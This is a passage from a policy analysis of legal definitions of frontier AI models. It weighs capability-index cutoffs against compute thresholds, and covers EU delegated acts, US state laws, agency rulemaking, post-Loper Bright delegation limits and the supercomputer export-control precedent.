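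For models near the cutoff, the outcome would depend on how much certainty the Commission required. Suppose it read "most advanced" as within 5 points of the leader. GPT-5.5 Pro missed that cutoff by 0.3 points and had a roughly 40 to 45 percent probability of truly being within it. OpenAI could have rebutted the presumption if it only had to show that the model was more likely outside the cutoff than within it, but not if the Commission required a probability below 5 percent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 3 points lower, the result under the stricter test would have depended on how the analyst treated errors shared between models. A law that uses an index therefore has to state a standard of proof as well as a cutoff.

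#### The power to change the threshold

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. *Chapter XI* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting the delegated act, and to notify the European Parliament and the Council as soon as it has adopted it. An index cutoff could therefore enter European law without a new statute. The Joint Research Centre has already published outside studies to inform such decisions, including the proposal to score models against a reference model.

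In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the European Commission would brief governments that September on its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the EU AI Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for developers.

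The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by the end of November 2026. Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline its research service updated in October, attributes those amendments to other problems, such as missing technical standards. In the last week of November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* listed evaluations among the topics on which the panel was still deciding what to do.

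### What the American laws use now

The American statutes have converged on compute. Maldonado's survey gives the position in three states and in a federal draft:

| Law or draft | Test for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | the same, since amendments in March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | the same |
| Great American AI Act (bipartisan House draft) | the same |

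None of these laws uses an index score. New York's law originally covered distilled models too, and had a $100 million cost floor like the one in SB 1047. The March amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. This made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it removed the only provision in these laws aimed directly at distillation.

California's law requires an annual reassessment of its definition. Maldonado considers this weaker than the Commission's power to amend the European threshold. A yearly review would also be slow for a fixed index cutoff, because the top score would rise about 14 points between reviews at the recent rate of progress reported by Epoch.

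Maldonado would instead leave the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in consultation with industry. Sexton also wants the federal government to designate models based on capability, in coordination with CAISI, because only it can impose one standard across state borders. Neither proposes an index or a number. CAISI is a plausible choice because it already tests models, but its closer cooperation with developers is voluntary. If its scores determined who had legal duties, it would need the power to require access to models.

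A Congress that considers an index cutoff in 2027 will have a different majority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres.

*Legal Considerations* describes another kind of definition, based on what the regulator already knows. The US Toxic Substances Control Act defines new chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list is legally "new" and subject to stricter rules. An AI regulator could keep a list of models it has examined and treat a model as frontier if its index score is higher than that of every model on the list. Models would then leave the category when the regulator understood them, rather than when a competitor released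 something better. If the regulator worked slowly, many models would remain in the category, which would give it a reason to work faster.

### Duties that begin before there is a score

A law based only on scores could not impose duties before or during training, because there would be no finished model to test. *Legal Considerations* treats this as a serious limit on capability-based definitions, although such definitions can still support rules that apply between training and release.

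The best reply is to give different duties different triggers:

| Duty | When it is needed | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator, protect the model against theft | before and during training | planned training compute |
| Test or audit the model before release | after training | results on a prescribed set of benchmarks |
| Report incidents, repeat the audit | after release | published index score |

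A law could also base early duties on a developer's forecast of how a large training run will turn out, borrowing SB 1047's phrase "could reasonably be expected." Developers usually have such a forecast, because they would not otherwise spend the money. But forecasts can be wrong, and a developer might give the regulator a lower estimate than it gives investors, so the law would have to require developers to keep the documents behind their estimate.

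A newly released model also has no score until it has enough benchmark results, so a law that exempts unscored models would leave out the newest ones. A legislator could presume that a new model is frontier if its developer's previous model was above the cutoff, until a score shows otherwise. This would briefly cover some cheap, small models from leading companies, but those companies could end the presumption quickly by having the models tested.

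### Models that stay inside the company

A model that its developer uses only internally has no public score. The developer may have kept it internal because it is too risky or too commercially valuable to release. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so even a good index would not bring those models under the Act's rules for general-purpose models unless the definition changed.

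A law could require developers to run a prescribed set of benchmarks on any internal model above a compute threshold and report the results confidentially to the regulator. The regulator could then place the model on the public scale if the set included enough benchmarks that had also been run on public models. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI shows how this can fail, because it shares too few results with the public index to connect the two.

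Confidential scores would cause problems under a distance rule. Suppose the cutoff is five points below the top score, the leading public model scores 167, and a company has an unreleased model at 175. Counting the unreleased model would raise the cutoff from 162 to 170. Every public model would then lose its frontier status, and outsiders could not check why. A better rule would calculate the cutoff from released models and use a confidential score only to decide the status of the unreleased model itself.

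### Who controls the yardstick

If a statute simply referred to "the ECI", Epoch AI's technical decisions would have legal effects. Adding a benchmark or rescaling the index could bring a company under the law or exempt it. Epoch could also stop publishing the index. It never agreed to act as a regulator, and companies just above the line would have a strong incentive to lobby or sue it.

A rule could name a particular edition of the index. That protects developers from surprises, but the edition becomes less useful as its benchmarks get too easy, and it has no scores for later models unless somebody keeps calculating them by the old method. A live index stays useful but lets its publisher change which models the law covers. As a compromise, the regulator could adopt one edition for a fixed period, say six months, after publishing it in advance and letting developers correct errors in their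 results.

A public body could also run the calculation itself. Epoch publishes its code and fitting the index takes seconds, so the expensive part would be the testing. The EU has some of the necessary institutions, including a scientific panel that advises the European Commission on model classification and evaluation methods. American courts would probably also accept a public index more readily than a private one, because they already worry about how much power Congress gives to agencies, and a private publisher is even further from democratic control.

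Europe's experience with technical standards is less encouraging. Under the AI Act, companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with its requirements, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems. According to the Parliament's timeline, the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. By October 2026, one standard had appeared. If a regulator waited for standards bodies to formally agree on an index, several generations of models could be released first.

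### The incentive to score low

Developers currently want high benchmark scores because customers and investors look at them. A legal cutoff would give some developers a reason to want lower scores. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have something to gain from changing it.

Developers have the strongest incentive to lower a model's score when it is just above the cutoff, because a small reduction would remove a large burden. Any developer in this position can gain if the cutoff is fixed. If the cutoff is instead set at a distance below the leader's score, the leader gains nothing from scoring slightly lower, because it is still the leader and the lower cutoff covers more of its competitors.

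If a law covers only models that meet both a compute test and an index test, a developer can avoid coverage by falling short on either one. If meeting either test is enough, a low index score does not exempt a model whose compute is above the threshold. This is a good reason to make either test sufficient for the duties that companies would most like to avoid.

Independent testing is the main protection. Uuk reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the AI Act's heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. A regulator could also penalise misleading results and designate a model whose score looks implausible given its compute, predecessors or performance in use. Commercial pressure would help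 too, as Hobbhahn and colleagues expect, but only for models that a company is trying to sell on their general ability.

### Statute or regulation

A legislator who accepts these replies still has to decide whether to put the number in a statute, which the legislature enacts, or in a regulation, which an agency issues under powers that a statute gives it. *Legal Considerations* describes the trade-off in American law. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but amending it takes a great deal of political effort. An agency can bring in specialists and revise its rules more easily. Many laws put a general definition in the statute and technical detail in a regulation.

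Even regulations change slowly compared with AI. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. Reaching the final rule takes several months to several years. A White House office also reviews the costs and benefits of economically important rules, which typically adds months.

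Suppose an agency had proposed a fixed cutoff of 162 in September 2026, 5 points below the leading score, and the rule took effect 18 months later. If the leading score kept rising by 14 points a year, the cutoff would by then be 26 points below it.

Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or limiting the comment period. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. But these shortcuts give the public less chance to point out mistakes, which is a real drawback when the rule depends on a statistical model that few people have checked.

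It would be better for the regulation to set the cutoff by a formula. If the cutoff were "within 5 points of the highest score in the agency's quarterly table", the agency could update the table without rewriting the rule. The public would comment once, on the formula, and developers could still challenge errors in the table. The formula would need separate entry and exit cutoffs, or a notice period, so that a single release did not change several companies' duties overnight.

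### How far Congress can delegate

American courts have recently become less willing to let agencies fill gaps in statutes. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now follow an agency's interpretation only as far as they find it persuasive.

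*Legal Considerations* illustrates the effect with a case about electric motors. A federal law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition left some doubt about which sizes counted. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to it under *Chevron*. Today a court would compare the two readings for itself, and the department might lose.

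"Frontier model" is at least as ambiguous as "small electric motor". If Congress used the term without saying who may define it, an agency's index cutoff would be open to the same kind of lawsuit. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term, so careful drafting solves much of the problem.

The authorisation also has to be broad enough to let an agency replace compute with an index, which the final version of SB 1047 would not have allowed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed letting a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The final version let a state agency update only the compute thresholds, so it could have changed 10^26 to another number but could not have changed the metric. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the agency could not change the cost thresholds either.

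A very broad authorisation has its own legal risk. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then tries to add a capability test because a new kind of system needs little compute. A sceptical court might rule that Congress had never clearly approved the expansion.

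The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate. The current test is easy to satisfy. A statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some judges want a stricter test under which Congress would make the policy decisions itself and leave only details to the agency.

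A statute written with these doctrines in mind would name the agency, state that it may define frontier models by measured capability, and explicitly mention indices built from benchmark results. It would also settle the policy questions, such as whether to examine the newest models or cover every model above a certain level of ability. The agency would then choose the index and how far below the leading model to set the cutoff. The statute would be easier to defend in court if it also limited that choice, for example by requiring a cutoff between 5 and 15 points below the leader on the ECI's present scale.

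### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a performance score. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined supercomputers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and restricted exports of machines above a threshold.

Ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to exceed the threshold. The Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to keep the controls from damaging the American computer industry. Later the measure stopped being a useful guide to what a computer could do. *Legal Considerations* concludes that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

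A fixed index cutoff would need repeated increases, most of which a distance or time-lag rule would avoid. Neither rule helps when the index stops measuring what matters. This can happen if the leading models approach the maximum score on most of its benchmarks, or if the important abilities shift to something the benchmarks do not test, such as how well many copies of a model work together. Scores would still appear on schedule after such a failure, and the formula would still produce a list of models.

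A law needs a way to replace the index as well as move the cutoff. It could require the regulator to check at every update how many benchmarks still separate the leading models, and to adopt a new index when too few do. The old cutoff should also have an expiry date. SB 1047 would have kept its original compute threshold in force until the agency adopted a new one, giving anyone who benefited from the old threshold a reason to delay. If an index cutoff expired unless the regulator renewed it, and a deliberately low compute threshold applied in the meantime, the affected companies would have a reason to press for a working replacement.
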